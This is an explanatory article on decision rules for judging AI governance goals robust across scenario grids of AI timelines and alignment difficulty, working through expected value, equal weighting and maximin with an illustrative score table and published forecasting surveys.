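# Decision rules for calling an AI governance goal robust across scenarios

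## Scenario grids, scores and what "robust" can mean

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and agreements through which governments and companies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. People who set priorities in this field have to choose among policy aims before they know how the technology will develop. One tool they can use is a scenario grid, a table in which each column describes a possible future and each row is a policy aim, or *goal*. Analysts score every goal in every scenario and call a goal "robust" if it does well enough across the scenarios.

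Whether a goal does well enough to be called robust depends on the *decision rule*, the procedure for ranking goals from their scores across scenarios. Analysts use several such rules, so two who agree on every score can still rank different goals first.

### The axes and the cells

Three uncertainties recur in AI scenario work. *Timelines* are the years left until AI systems can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, a threshold many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI then moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Alignment difficulty* is how hard it is to build very capable AI systems that reliably do what people intend.

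Opinions on each differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power give central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers it cites gives a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, while some heads of leading laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. Definitions also vary, including those of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

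Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, calls such uncertainties "strategic parameters". Choosing one value for each parameter gives a *scenario cell*, or cell. Two values for timelines (long, short) and two for alignment (easy, hard) make four cells, and three values of each make nine. Adding two values for takeoff speed to the four-cell grid doubles it to eight. A study by Kilian and colleagues, which Convergence Analysis reviews, lists 14 parameters whose values combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Convergence Analysis says people can reason through the cells by hand for up to around four to six parameters.

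Analysts therefore keep few axes. Takeoff speed is a natural one to drop because, as Martin, Bullock and Katzke argue in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, longer timelines generally imply slower takeoff. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses one axis for the speed of progress and another for whether AI development is concentrated in one dominant actor or split among several competing ones. It has no axis for alignment. A goal that looks robust on one pair of axes may look fragile on another.

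Convergence Analysis warns that judging a goal on each axis separately misses the axes' combined effects. For example, someone may generally prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, and easy alignment to hard, but prefer AGI in five years if alignment turns out to be easy, because the benefits would come sooner.

### A worked table

The table below shows scores for four goals in each of four cells, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher is better. The scores are invented for illustration.

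| Goal | Long timelines, easy alignment | Long timelines, hard alignment | Short timelines, easy alignment | Short timelines, hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 9 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Verification | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Incident response | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| State-led project | 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

"Licensing" means that companies need a licence and must pass outside testing for frontier models (the most capable AI models of their day). "Verification" means the technical and legal methods states could use to check that others are keeping to an international halt in AI development. "Incident response" means reporting AI accidents and having the capacity to deal with an emergency. The "state-led project" is a single, government-directed national effort that replaces competing companies.

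A score measures how well a goal does in a cell *if people achieve it*. The 9 for licensing under long timelines and easy alignment leaves out the chance that a legislature will pass a licensing law and the chance that timelines will be long, so an analyst can factor these in later without counting them twice. Every column uses the same scale, so the low scores on the far right mean that nothing on the list helps much in that cell.

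The scores in each row follow a rough logic. Licensing is useful when a regulator has years to hire staff and improve its tests, and does little when AGI arrives before the regulator is ready. Verification is most useful when alignment is hard and states have time to build the means of checking. Incident response is modestly useful in every scenario. The state-led project is the riskiest of the four. Shorter timelines raise its score from 5 to 9 if alignment is easy, but lower it from 1 to 0 if alignment is hard. This is a combined effect, because whether short timelines help the project depends on how hard alignment is.

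### Risk and deep uncertainty

The table has no probabilities, and much of the dispute over decision rules is about whether anyone can supply them. Decision theorists speak of *risk* when the decision-maker knows the probability of each possible outcome, as a roulette player does. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished such cases from those where the probabilities can't be measured, which he called "uncertainty". Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, an introduction for students, turns this distinction into a scale that runs from certainty through risk and partial knowledge of the probabilities to complete ignorance of them. Hansson suggests that most decisions fall somewhere in the middle. For example, a person who leaves the umbrella at home may have no figure for the chance of rain but still be sure that it is between 5 and 99 per cent.

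*Deep uncertainty* means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of possible futures. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018), a study of environmental planning, describes it as being able to list plausible futures but not rank them by likelihood. This can result from missing data or from disagreement between well-informed parties. Some writers define the term more broadly. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018), for example, includes doubt about which actions will be available and how to value their outcomes.

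AI timelines fit both parts of the description. AGI has not arrived by any agreed definition, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. People also disagree even when they share evidence. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often come to very different conclusions. Convergence Analysis cites a forecasting tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record on other questions) debated for months without converging on AI risk.

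This is not complete ignorance, however. Sarma and colleagues rate the growth of computing power and the general shift towards earlier forecasts as strong signals, and predictions of a specific year as weak ones. So an analyst may well know something about which columns deserve more weight without being able to defend a number for each.

### What every rule takes for granted

Decision rules of this kind operate on a finished table, and finishing it involves assumptions that no rule can check.

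The list of goals is fixed. Hansson notes that decision theory usually treats the options as a closed set and as mutually exclusive, although in practice people keep thinking of new ones. Governance goals are not mutually exclusive either, since a government can license frontier models and build an emergency service at the same time. The standard remedy is to give the combination its own row. That row must be scored separately, because adding up the two existing rows would miss that the goals may reinforce each other or compete for the same scarce engineers.

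The list of cells is also fixed, and it has to cover everything that matters. "Short" and "long" must together include every date, and the scorers must use the same boundary between them. The table has no column for a war over chip factories, or for a form of AI that fits neither "easy" nor "hard", so these possibilities don't affect the result.

The last assumption is that pursuing a goal does not change which cell comes about. Helgeson reports that the standard advice is to structure a decision so that the states of the world are independent of the acts, both causally and in their probabilities. This assumption fits AI governance poorly. Martin, Bullock and Katzke point out that a state-led race for AGI may shorten timelines, and an international halt is meant to lengthen them. Convergence Analysis remarks that a parameter one actor must accept as given may be something another can change.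 The United States government can perhaps change the date of AGI, for example, but a small company cannot.

Redefining the axis can partly fix this problem. An analyst could sort the columns by how much more research and computing power AGI would require, which no policy changes. The date AGI arrives would then depend on both that requirement and the goal. The scores would have to account for each goal's effect on the date, which makes them harder to assign but keeps the columns independent of the goals being scored.

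### Dominance

An analyst can compare some goals without assigning probabilities to the cells. A goal is *dominated* if another goal matches or beats it in every cell and beats it in at least one. Suppose the table had a fifth row, a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, with the scores 6, 5, 3 and 1. Licensing does better in both long-timeline cells and equally well in the other two. The code can't beat licensing whatever the probabilities of the cells, so an analyst who must pick one goal can drop it.

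The argument holds only if the choice of goal doesn't affect which scenario occurs. Suppose one goal scores 6 under long timelines and 3 under short ones, and a rival scores 5 and 2. The first goal dominates. But if work on the first goal brings about short timelines while work on the rival leaves them long, the first scores 3 and the rival scores 5.

Even where the dominance argument is sound, it seldom narrows the choice much, and none of the four goals in the table is dominated. Verification scores higher than incident response in three cells but loses the fourth by 2 to 3. It also scores higher than the state-led project in three cells, but loses under short timelines and easy alignment, where the state-led project scores 9. Dominance is rare partly because a goal has to win every cell. If scores were random and without ties, a given goal would beat a given rival in all four cells one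 time in sixteen, and in all eight cells of a larger grid one time in 256. The other reason is that a goal usually gets onto a serious list because somebody has in mind a future in which it would be the best one to have pursued.

### Competing senses of "robust"

After removing the dominated rows, the analyst has to trade a gain in one cell against a loss in another, and the word "robust" gives little guidance on how. McPhail and colleagues ask whether it refers to insensitivity to which scenario occurs, reducing regret, or avoiding very bad outcomes. Insensitivity alone is a poor standard, because a goal that scored 2 in every cell would be perfectly insensitive even though incident response would score higher in every cell.

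Writers on AI also use "robust" loosely. Sarma and colleagues recommend "robust-across-scenarios" investments, such as expertise in evaluating AI systems and forums for international coordination, and look for strategies that perform "reasonably well" across plausible futures. That is a sensible aim, but applying it to a table requires deciding what score counts as reasonable. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) ties robustness to whether policies and institutions keep functioning when the assumptions behind them fail. This idea is more demanding, and a grid can only partly test it, because the grid has columns only for assumptions that somebody thought to question.

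Four decision rules make the word precise:

- **Expected value** averages a goal's scores, weighting each by the probability of its cell. *Equal weighting* is the special case in which every cell has the same probability.
- **Maximin** selects the goal whose worst score is highest.
- **Minimax regret** works with shortfalls. The regret of a goal in a cell is the best score that any goal reaches there minus its own score, and the rule selects the goal whose largest regret is smallest.
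- **A satisficing threshold** is a score that counts as good enough, and the rule prefers the goal that reaches it in the most cells.

### Ordinal and interval scores

These rules also differ in how much information they require scores to carry. Scores are *ordinal* if only their order is meaningful. Traffic-light ratings are ordinal. Green is better than amber and amber is better than red, but nobody can say whether the two steps are the same size. Scores are *interval* if the differences between them are also meaningful, so that a rise from 1 to 3 is as much of an improvement as a rise from 7 to 9.

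Maximin and satisficing work with traffic-light ratings, because an analyst can find each goal's worst colour, or count the scenarios in which it reaches at least amber, without doing arithmetic on the colours. Both rules do require a common order across scenarios, so that green in one is better than amber in any other. If experts have only ranked the goals from first to fourth within each scenario, second place in a mild scenario can't be compared with second place in a disastrous one, and only dominance remains usable.

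Averages and regrets involve adding and subtracting, so they need interval scores. Hansson likewise lists maximin as a rule that needs only preferences, and minimax regret and equal weighting as rules that need numerical utilities. In the worked table, changing every 5 to a 7 leaves the order of all the scores the same, because no score lies between 5 and 8. Yet the average for verification rises from 5 to 6, while licensing stays at 5.25 and drops from first place to second. The regret of verification under long timelines and easy alignment shrinks from 4 to 2. Maximin gives the same answer before and after. If the experts meant their numbers only as an order, licensing led on the average only because of which numbers they happened to use.

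Expert scores often lie between the two types. A panel may be confident that the gap between 9 and 5 is larger than the gap between 4 and 3, but have no view on whether it is four times as large. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, who study decisions with such information, warn that pretending to know exact utilities can lead to bad choices, just as false precision about probabilities can. An analyst who rejects probabilities as guesswork but averages colour codes is still assuming more precision about utilities than the codes provide.

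If the scores in the table are treated as interval scores, each of the four goals ranks first under at least one rule. Licensing ranks first under equal weighting, incident response under maximin, and verification under minimax regret. The state-led project ranks first under expected value if enough of the probability is on short timelines with easy alignment.

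## Expected value: weighting each cell by its probability

Expected value is the only one of the four rules that needs a probability for every cell. For a grid of four cells, with probabilities p₁ to p₄ that add up to 1 and scores s₁ to s₄, the formula is:

expected value = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + p₄s₄

The goal with the highest total ranks first.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of short timelines at 0.7 and the chance of easy alignment at 0.6, and treats the two as independent. This means that finding out how long timelines are would not change the analyst's view of how hard alignment is. Each cell's probability is then a product of two numbers. Short timelines with easy alignment get 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and short timelines with hard alignment get 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The two long-timeline cells get 0.18 (easy) and 0.12 (hard). For licensing, the sum is:

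(0.18 × 9) + (0.12 × 8) + (0.42 × 3) + (0.28 × 1) = 4.12

The table below gives the totals for all four goals, next to their totals under equal weighting, where every cell has a probability of 0.25.

| Goal | Probabilities 0.18, 0.12, 0.42, 0.28 | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 4.12 | 5.25 |
| Verification | 4.52 | 5.00 |
| Incident response | 3.72 | 3.75 |
| State-led project | 4.80 | 3.75 |

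The state-led project has the highest expected value under the analyst's probabilities, but 3.78 of its 4.80 points come from one cell, short timelines with easy alignment. Equal weighting cuts that cell's probability from 0.42 to 0.25, and the project falls to joint last. Licensing rises from third place to first because most of its value is in the long-timeline cells.

### Savage's argument

A common reason for averaging is that it works well over many repetitions, as it does for a casino. That reason is weak here, since AGI will arrive only once. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage gave an argument that does not depend on repetition. He proposed seven axioms for rational preferences between acts with uncertain results. Anyone whose preferences satisfy them behaves as if they assigned a probability to every state of the world and a utility to every outcome, and chose the act with the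 highest expected utility. Pawitan and Lee write in *On rereading Savage* (2021) that a person who accepts the axioms must treat all uncertainties like ordinary probability.

Probability in this sense is a degree of belief that shows in a person's choices. Pawitan and Lee illustrate it with a betting game based on earlier work by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. One player names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens. The other player then decides who buys the ticket and who sells it. Someone who thinks the event has a one-in-four chance should name $25, because a lower price risks having to sell too cheaply and a higher one risks overpaying. The event can be a one-off, such as the arrival of AGI before 2035. The game assumes that the stakes are small and that the player has an exact price in mind.

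The most distinctive axiom is the *sure-thing principle*. Applied to a scenario table, it means that a cell where two goals score the same should not affect the choice between them. Licensing and verification both score 8 under long timelines and hard alignment. If both scored 2 there instead, a person who preferred licensing should still prefer it. Expected value satisfies the principle because the shared score adds the same amount to both totals.

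People often break this principle when they don't know the odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than "red or yellow". The first preference implies that black has a probability below one third, and the second implies that it is above one third. Defenders of the axioms regard this as a mistake, while critics regard it as a sensible response to missing information. Savage meant the axioms as a guide to how people should choose. Pawitan and Lee report that Savage corrected a personal reaction to a similar puzzle by Maurice Allais to make it fit the axioms.

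Another axiom requires that people can compare every pair of acts. Pawitan and Lee acknowledge the usual worry that people have no settled preference between options they have hardly thought about. The worry is greater under deep uncertainty, because an analyst may think hard about licensing and the state-led project and still be unable to rank them.

Someone who accepts all seven axioms should have some set of probabilities, but the axioms don't determine which. Assigning short timelines a probability of either 0.7 or 0.2 would satisfy them.

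### Best guesses and what can go wrong with them

In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome recommends keeping to expected value in climate policy even without firm probabilities, and estimating the probabilities as well as one can. This advice is attractive because it uses whatever the analyst knows. An analyst with good reason to think that short timelines are more likely than long ones would waste that knowledge by ignoring probabilities.

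Many specialists in deep uncertainty think expected value is unhelpful when there is so little evidence to constrain the probabilities, as Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) report in *Tough enough?*. The best goal under one guess may be very bad under another that fits the evidence equally well. If the chance of easy alignment is 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the chance of short timelines stays at 0.7, the state-led project drops from 4.80 to 1.80 and comes last, while verification drops only from 4.52 to 4.04 and comes first. Choosing verification over the state-led project therefore loses 0.28 points if the original guess is right and gains 2.24 if the other one is.

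A defender of expected value can reply that someone who takes both guesses seriously should average them. If each guess is equally credible, the chance of easy alignment is 0.4, and verification has a higher expected value than the state-led project, 4.28 to 3.30. On this view, the rule is sound, and the mistake was to rely on a single estimate. But averaging requires a weight for each guess. An analyst who can't defend 0.6 against 0.2 may be no better able to defend weighting them equally, which is why some prefer to work with the whole range of probabilities.

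### Splitting cells

Equal weighting requires no probability estimates. It is based on the *principle of indifference*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in 1774: states whose probabilities are unknown should be treated as equally likely. The result still depends on how many states the analyst chooses to include in the grid.

Suppose the analyst adds takeoff speed, but only to the short-timeline cells, because long timelines generally imply a slow takeoff. Each of those two cells splits into one with fast takeoff and one with slow, so the grid now has six cells. With the scores unchanged and a weight of one sixth per cell, verification has the highest expected value (4.50), followed by licensing (4.17), the state-led project (4.00) and incident response (3.67). Splitting the cells has raised the implied chance of short timelines from one half to two thirds without any new evidence about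 AI.

The economist Ken Binmore considers this kind of sensitivity fatal to equal weighting. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that the objection proves too much, because every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities has the same weakness. The proof needs only three options:

| Option | State 1 | State 2, first part | State 2, second part |
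|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When A and B are the only options and state 2 is undivided, A scores 2 and 1, and B scores 1 and 2. They differ only in which state brings the better result, so a person with no idea which state is more likely should be indifferent between them. If splitting state 2 in two makes no difference, the person is still indifferent, and adding C to the list should not change that. But B and C also differ only by a swap, this time between state 1 and the second part of state 2, so the person should be indifferent between them too. It follows that A and C are equally good. Yet C matches A in two columns and beats it in the remaining one, so C dominates A and should rank above it.

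One of the assumptions has to go, and Gustafsson argues that the most dispensable is that splitting makes no difference. Maximin and minimax regret ignore duplicated cells, but both rank A and C equally in this table.

Gustafsson says that this leaves the problem unsolved for everyone. One possible solution is to count two states as different whenever some possible option would turn out differently in them. The split by takeoff speed is legitimate by that standard, even though it changes none of the four goals' scores, because other options would be affected. For example, a plan for shutting down data centres in an emergency would surely do better in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. But Gustafsson notes that the standard would probably create a huge number of states, because almost any distinction matters to some possible option.

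The problem disappears if the analyst has real probabilities. Splitting a cell with a probability of 0.42 produces two cells whose probabilities add to 0.42, so every goal's total stays the same. This is a reason to state probabilities openly, because equal weighting also assigns them, based on how finely the analyst happened to divide the grid.

### Changing the scale

Multiplying every score by ten, or adding five to every score, doesn't change the ranking by expected value, but stretching or compressing part of the scale can, as turning every 5 into a 7 did earlier. If the scorers decide that a step at the bottom of the scale matters more than a step at the top, they might replace each score with its square root. A 9 then becomes a 3 and a 1 stays a 1, so the gap between them shrinks from eight points to two.

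Under equal weighting, verification now beats licensing 2.18 to 2.14, because licensing loses much of the advantage of its 9. The effect is larger with the analyst's original probabilities, where the state-led project falls from first to last with 1.78 and verification leads with 2.08.

Scorers can test which scale is right by asking what certain score they would accept in place of a gamble. An even chance of 0 or 10 is as good as a certain 5 on the original scale, but only as good as a certain 2.5 on the square-root scale. Someone who thinks of 0 as a catastrophe might accept even less than 2.5 to avoid the risk. Savage's theorem is about utilities, which already reflect such attitudes to risk, so it doesn't justify averaging scores that a panel assigned on some other basis, such as how fully a policy would meet its stated aims.

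### The chance of achieving the goal

The scores in the worked table assume that people achieve the goal. To allow for failure, an analyst can give failure a score of zero and multiply each goal's expected value by its chance of success. Suppose the state-led project has a 0.5 chance of success and verification has a 0.6 chance. The state-led project then scores 0.5 × 4.80 = 2.40 and verification scores 0.6 × 4.52 = 2.71, which reverses their order. Verification also stays ahead of licensing if licensing's chance of success is below about 0.66, and ahead of incident response if that goal's chance is below about 0.73. Incident response could easily have a higher chance than that, since setting up an emergency service is a much smaller task than setting up an international inspection system.

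Scoring failure as 0 strongly affects the result. In the worked table, the state-led project scores 0 under short timelines and hard alignment, which is the worst result on the list. If failure means muddling through with existing laws, it may deserve a higher score. Once failure is worth more than 3.12 points, the state-led project moves back ahead of verification, because it fails more often and so gains more from a higher failure score. The two goals may also fail in different ways, since a failed attempt at verification could leave behind useful inspection technology, while a failed national project could leave behind an arms race.

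A single success rate also hides differences between cells. Verification might succeed 95 per cent of the time under long timelines and 45 per cent under short ones. With a 0.7 chance of short timelines, the overall rate is still 0.6, but the expected value rises from 2.71 to 2.96 because verification succeeds more often in the cells where it is most useful. It is therefore safer to adjust each cell's score by its own success rate before averaging than to adjust the total afterwards.

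### Where the probabilities could come from

In 2025 and 2026, analysts gained several new sources of estimates for the timelines axis. The largest is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. More than 300 experts take part, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

Readers can easily mistake a survey answer for a cell probability. *Introducing LEAP*, published in November 2025, at first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of "slow" progress. Readers pointed out that the survey had instead asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, and the institute corrected the wording. A forecaster who expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" may be almost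 certain that "rapid" will lose the vote.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked respondents for the probability that each of three scenarios would best match the level of AI ability reached by 2030. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The researchers checked that each person's three probabilities added up to one. The 69 economists gave averages of 38.6 per cent for slow, 47.4 for moderate and 14.0 for rapid. The 38 superforecasters gave a higher average for slow, at 45.0 per cent, and a lower one for rapid, at 12.6.

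The answers behind these averages varied widely. Among the survey's AI experts, the middle half of the answers for the slow scenario ran from 16.5 to 60 per cent. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but few took part, and the final sample contained 121. Sarma and colleagues list selection bias, anchoring and sensitivity to question framing among the standard weaknesses of expert surveys.

An analyst also has to decide which of the three scenarios count as "short timelines". The results below keep the chance of easy alignment at 0.6 and use the economists' averages. If only the rapid scenario counts as short, the probability of short timelines is 0.14, and licensing has an expected value of 7.70, well ahead of verification at 5.86. If the moderate scenario counts too, the probability is 0.614, and three goals almost tie, with verification at 4.73, licensing at 4.67 and the state-led project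 at 4.63. The narrower reading fits the worked table better because the moderate scenario falls short of AGI, but a grid with a looser definition would give a different winner from the same survey.

The probability of a "short timelines" scenario also depends on the cutoff date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked LEAP members when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median forecast was a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives a rough overall chance of 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, so moving the cutoff from 2039 to 2065 triples the probability of "short timelines".

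Individual researchers differ even more than the panel averages suggest. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They discussed the chance that, before 2029, an "intelligence explosion" will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. Patel reports that neither thinks this is a huge difference, since the world needs a plan either way. But the difference can still affect which plan to choose. If we treat these numbers as the chance of short timelines and keep easy alignment at 0.6, licensing wins at both 20 and 50 per cent. The state-led project wins at 70 per cent, which "more than 50" allows.

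That month, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance, on the current trajectory, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The estimate assumes that nobody slows AI development down. Because verification is meant to make such a slowdown possible, the estimate can't serve as a fixed cell probability for judging verification.

Typical forecasts of AI progress appear to have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, compared predictions with outcomes over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In the LEAP survey in spring 2026, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI system would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software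 tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a system had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. These results are a reason to move some probability from long timelines to short ones, though an 18-month record is only weak evidence about forecasts that run for decades.

### Correlated axes

A survey that gives one probability for short timelines and another for easy alignment does not supply the probabilities of the cells. Multiplying the two is correct only if the axes are independent. The general formula is:

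P(short and easy) = P(short) × P(easy, given short)

If short timelines have a probability of 0.7 and easy alignment has a probability of 0.6, the cell that combines them could have any probability from 0.30 to 0.60. The lower limit is 0.30 because the two probabilities add up to 1.3 and so must overlap by at least 0.3, and the upper limit is the probability of easy alignment itself. The product, 0.42, is one value in this range. The expected value of the state-led project runs from 4.20 to 5.70 across the range, although the project happens to stay in first place throughout.

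With other numbers, correlation between the axes changes which goal scores higher. Suppose both axes have even odds. If they are independent, every cell has a probability of 0.25, and licensing leads verification by 5.25 to 5.00. If short timelines tend to go with easy alignment, "short and easy" and "long and hard" might each have a probability of 0.35, and the other two cells 0.15 each. The odds on each axis are still even, but verification now leads by 5.60 to 5.35.

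The axes in AI scenarios are probably correlated, and there are arguments for both directions. Short timelines leave less time for alignment research, so short timelines and hard alignment would go together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) offers some support. Experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But the estimates cover every kind of AI catastrophe, including deliberate misuse, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment.

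The opposite link is also plausible. Erdil and Kokotajlo, in their debate, discuss the idea that misalignment would slow down AI systems' improvement of AI. If so, hard alignment would tend to lengthen timelines, and short timelines would be a sign that alignment had turned out to be fairly easy.

To allow for correlation, an analyst has to ask experts conditional questions, such as how likely easy alignment is if AGI arrives before 2035 and how likely if it arrives later. This takes more work as the grid grows. A grid of three axes with two values each needs three probabilities if the axes are independent, and seven if they are not.

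AI systems may eventually answer such questions with little effort. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which a group of leading language models estimates the probability of various catastrophes. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that it remains unclear whether they can also make good conditional forecasts.

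## Maximin: judging a goal by its worst cell

An analyst who trusts none of these forecasts can rank the goals without them. *Maximin* needs only each goal's lowest score:

choose the goal with the largest min(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄)

In the worked table, the lowest scores are 1 for licensing, 2 for verification, 3 for incident response and 0 for the state-led project. Incident response therefore ranks first under maximin, although it tied for last under equal weighting.

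The maximin rule comes from the mathematician Abraham Wald, who wanted to know how people should act on sample data when they can't tell which of many possible states of the world produced it. According to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*, a paper he published in 1939 already defined "minimax" decision rules. The name differs because Wald counted losses instead of gains, and minimizing the largest loss is the same as maximizing the smallest gain. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, linked the theory to two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

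Sniedovich's tutorial *Wald's Mighty Maximin* explains the rule as a game. The decision-maker moves first by choosing a row of the table. An imaginary opponent called Nature then chooses the column that is worst for that row. The resulting score is the row's *security level*, and the decision-maker picks the row where it is highest. The game expresses the advice to assume the worst when the decision-maker has no information about which column is likelier, and it doesn't require believing that the world is hostile.

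### One column decides the result

Under maximin, the worst scenario can differ from goal to goal, but in the worked table all four goals score lowest under short timelines with hard alignment, so the other three scenarios don't affect the ranking. Licensing would still come third if it scored 10 in each of them. Incident response ranks ahead of verification because it scores 3 rather than 2 in the worst scenario, even though verification scores higher in the other three.

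The probability of the worst cell doesn't affect the maximin ranking either. Suppose short timelines with hard alignment had a probability of 0.01 and the other three cells 0.33 each. Licensing would have an expected value of 6.61 and incident response only 3.99, yet incident response would still rank first under maximin.

Sniedovich compares this caution to an insurance premium and gives an example in which the premium is high. A public facility needs protection from natural disasters. With the second-highest level of protection, the total cost of protection and damage is $6 million in four scenarios and $13 million in the fifth. With the highest level, it is $12 million in all five. Maximin selects the highest level, which costs $6 million more in four scenarios to save $1 million in the fifth.

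### The argument from Rawls and Gardiner

Most defenders of maximin recommend it only in special circumstances. The philosopher John Rawls described these in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which asks what basic rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. He argued that they would judge each society by the position of its worst-off members. Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb and did not think it applies generally.

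In 2006 another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, adapted Rawls's conditions to environmental precaution. In the version given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, maximin is plausible if:

1. nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimate is extremely insecure;
2. the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
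3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner illustrates the argument with a choice between two options. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the odds would surely choose the second, because an extra $50 is not worth an unknown risk of being shot.

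AI catastrophe meets the first condition only in part. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. But Sunstein also thinks that complete uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can usually put a probability within some range. In the worked table, if the other three cells are equally likely, incident response has the highest expected value only when the probability of short timelines with hard alignment is above two thirds. An analyst whose whole range is below two thirds therefore has a reason to doubt maximin's choice.

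Some arguments for attending to the worst case do not need the first condition. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from *risk avoidance*, the idea that worse scenarios deserve more attention whether or not their probabilities are known. Risk avoidance could justify giving the worst cell extra weight, but giving it all the weight requires a further argument.

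The second condition, that the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, is the hardest to meet. Sunstein objects that eliminating the worst scenarios for AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In the worked table, maximin guarantees a score of 3. If the scores are interval scores, a rise from 3 to 9 is worth twice as much as a rise from 0 to 3, so anyone who accepts the scores must care about gains above 3. Someone who cares little about those gains should change the scores. If each point above 3 counts for only a tenth of a point, the 9 for licensing becomes 3.6, and incident response wins even under equal weighting, with an average of 3.08 against 2.98 for verification. The scores then already include the caution, and averaging gives the same winner as maximin.

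A defender of maximin can reply that some outcomes are too bad for any potential gain to outweigh, a reading of the second condition that the encyclopedia attributes to Aldred. Human extinction is an obvious candidate. This reply helps maximin only if the goal that maximin selects rules out extinction.

The third condition raises the same difficulty. A catastrophe that kills much of humanity is unacceptable, but the guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable. If a 3 under short timelines and hard alignment means a contained disaster and a 2 means extinction, incident response protects something that the other goals put at risk. If a 3 also means a catastrophe, only slightly smaller or less likely, maximin guarantees nothing worth having. Readers can't tell from the score alone which is meant, so the scorers would have to describe the outcome in words.

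The fourth condition keeps far-fetched disasters from determining policy. Jeroen Hopster, writing on climate uncertainty, observes that scholars of precaution seem to agree on it despite their other disputes. AI catastrophe probably meets the condition, given the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts assigned. But any column an analyst adds must meet it too. Suppose a new column describes a war over chip factories, in which incident response scores 1 and every other goal scores at least 2. Verification would then have the best worst score, so the winner depends on whether such a war is realistic enough to include. Sunstein notes that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already involves a judgement about its probability.

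### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of the New York job is a dull life, and the worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street. Harsanyi concludes that nobody should base a decision entirely on an unlikely event without considering how unlikely it is.

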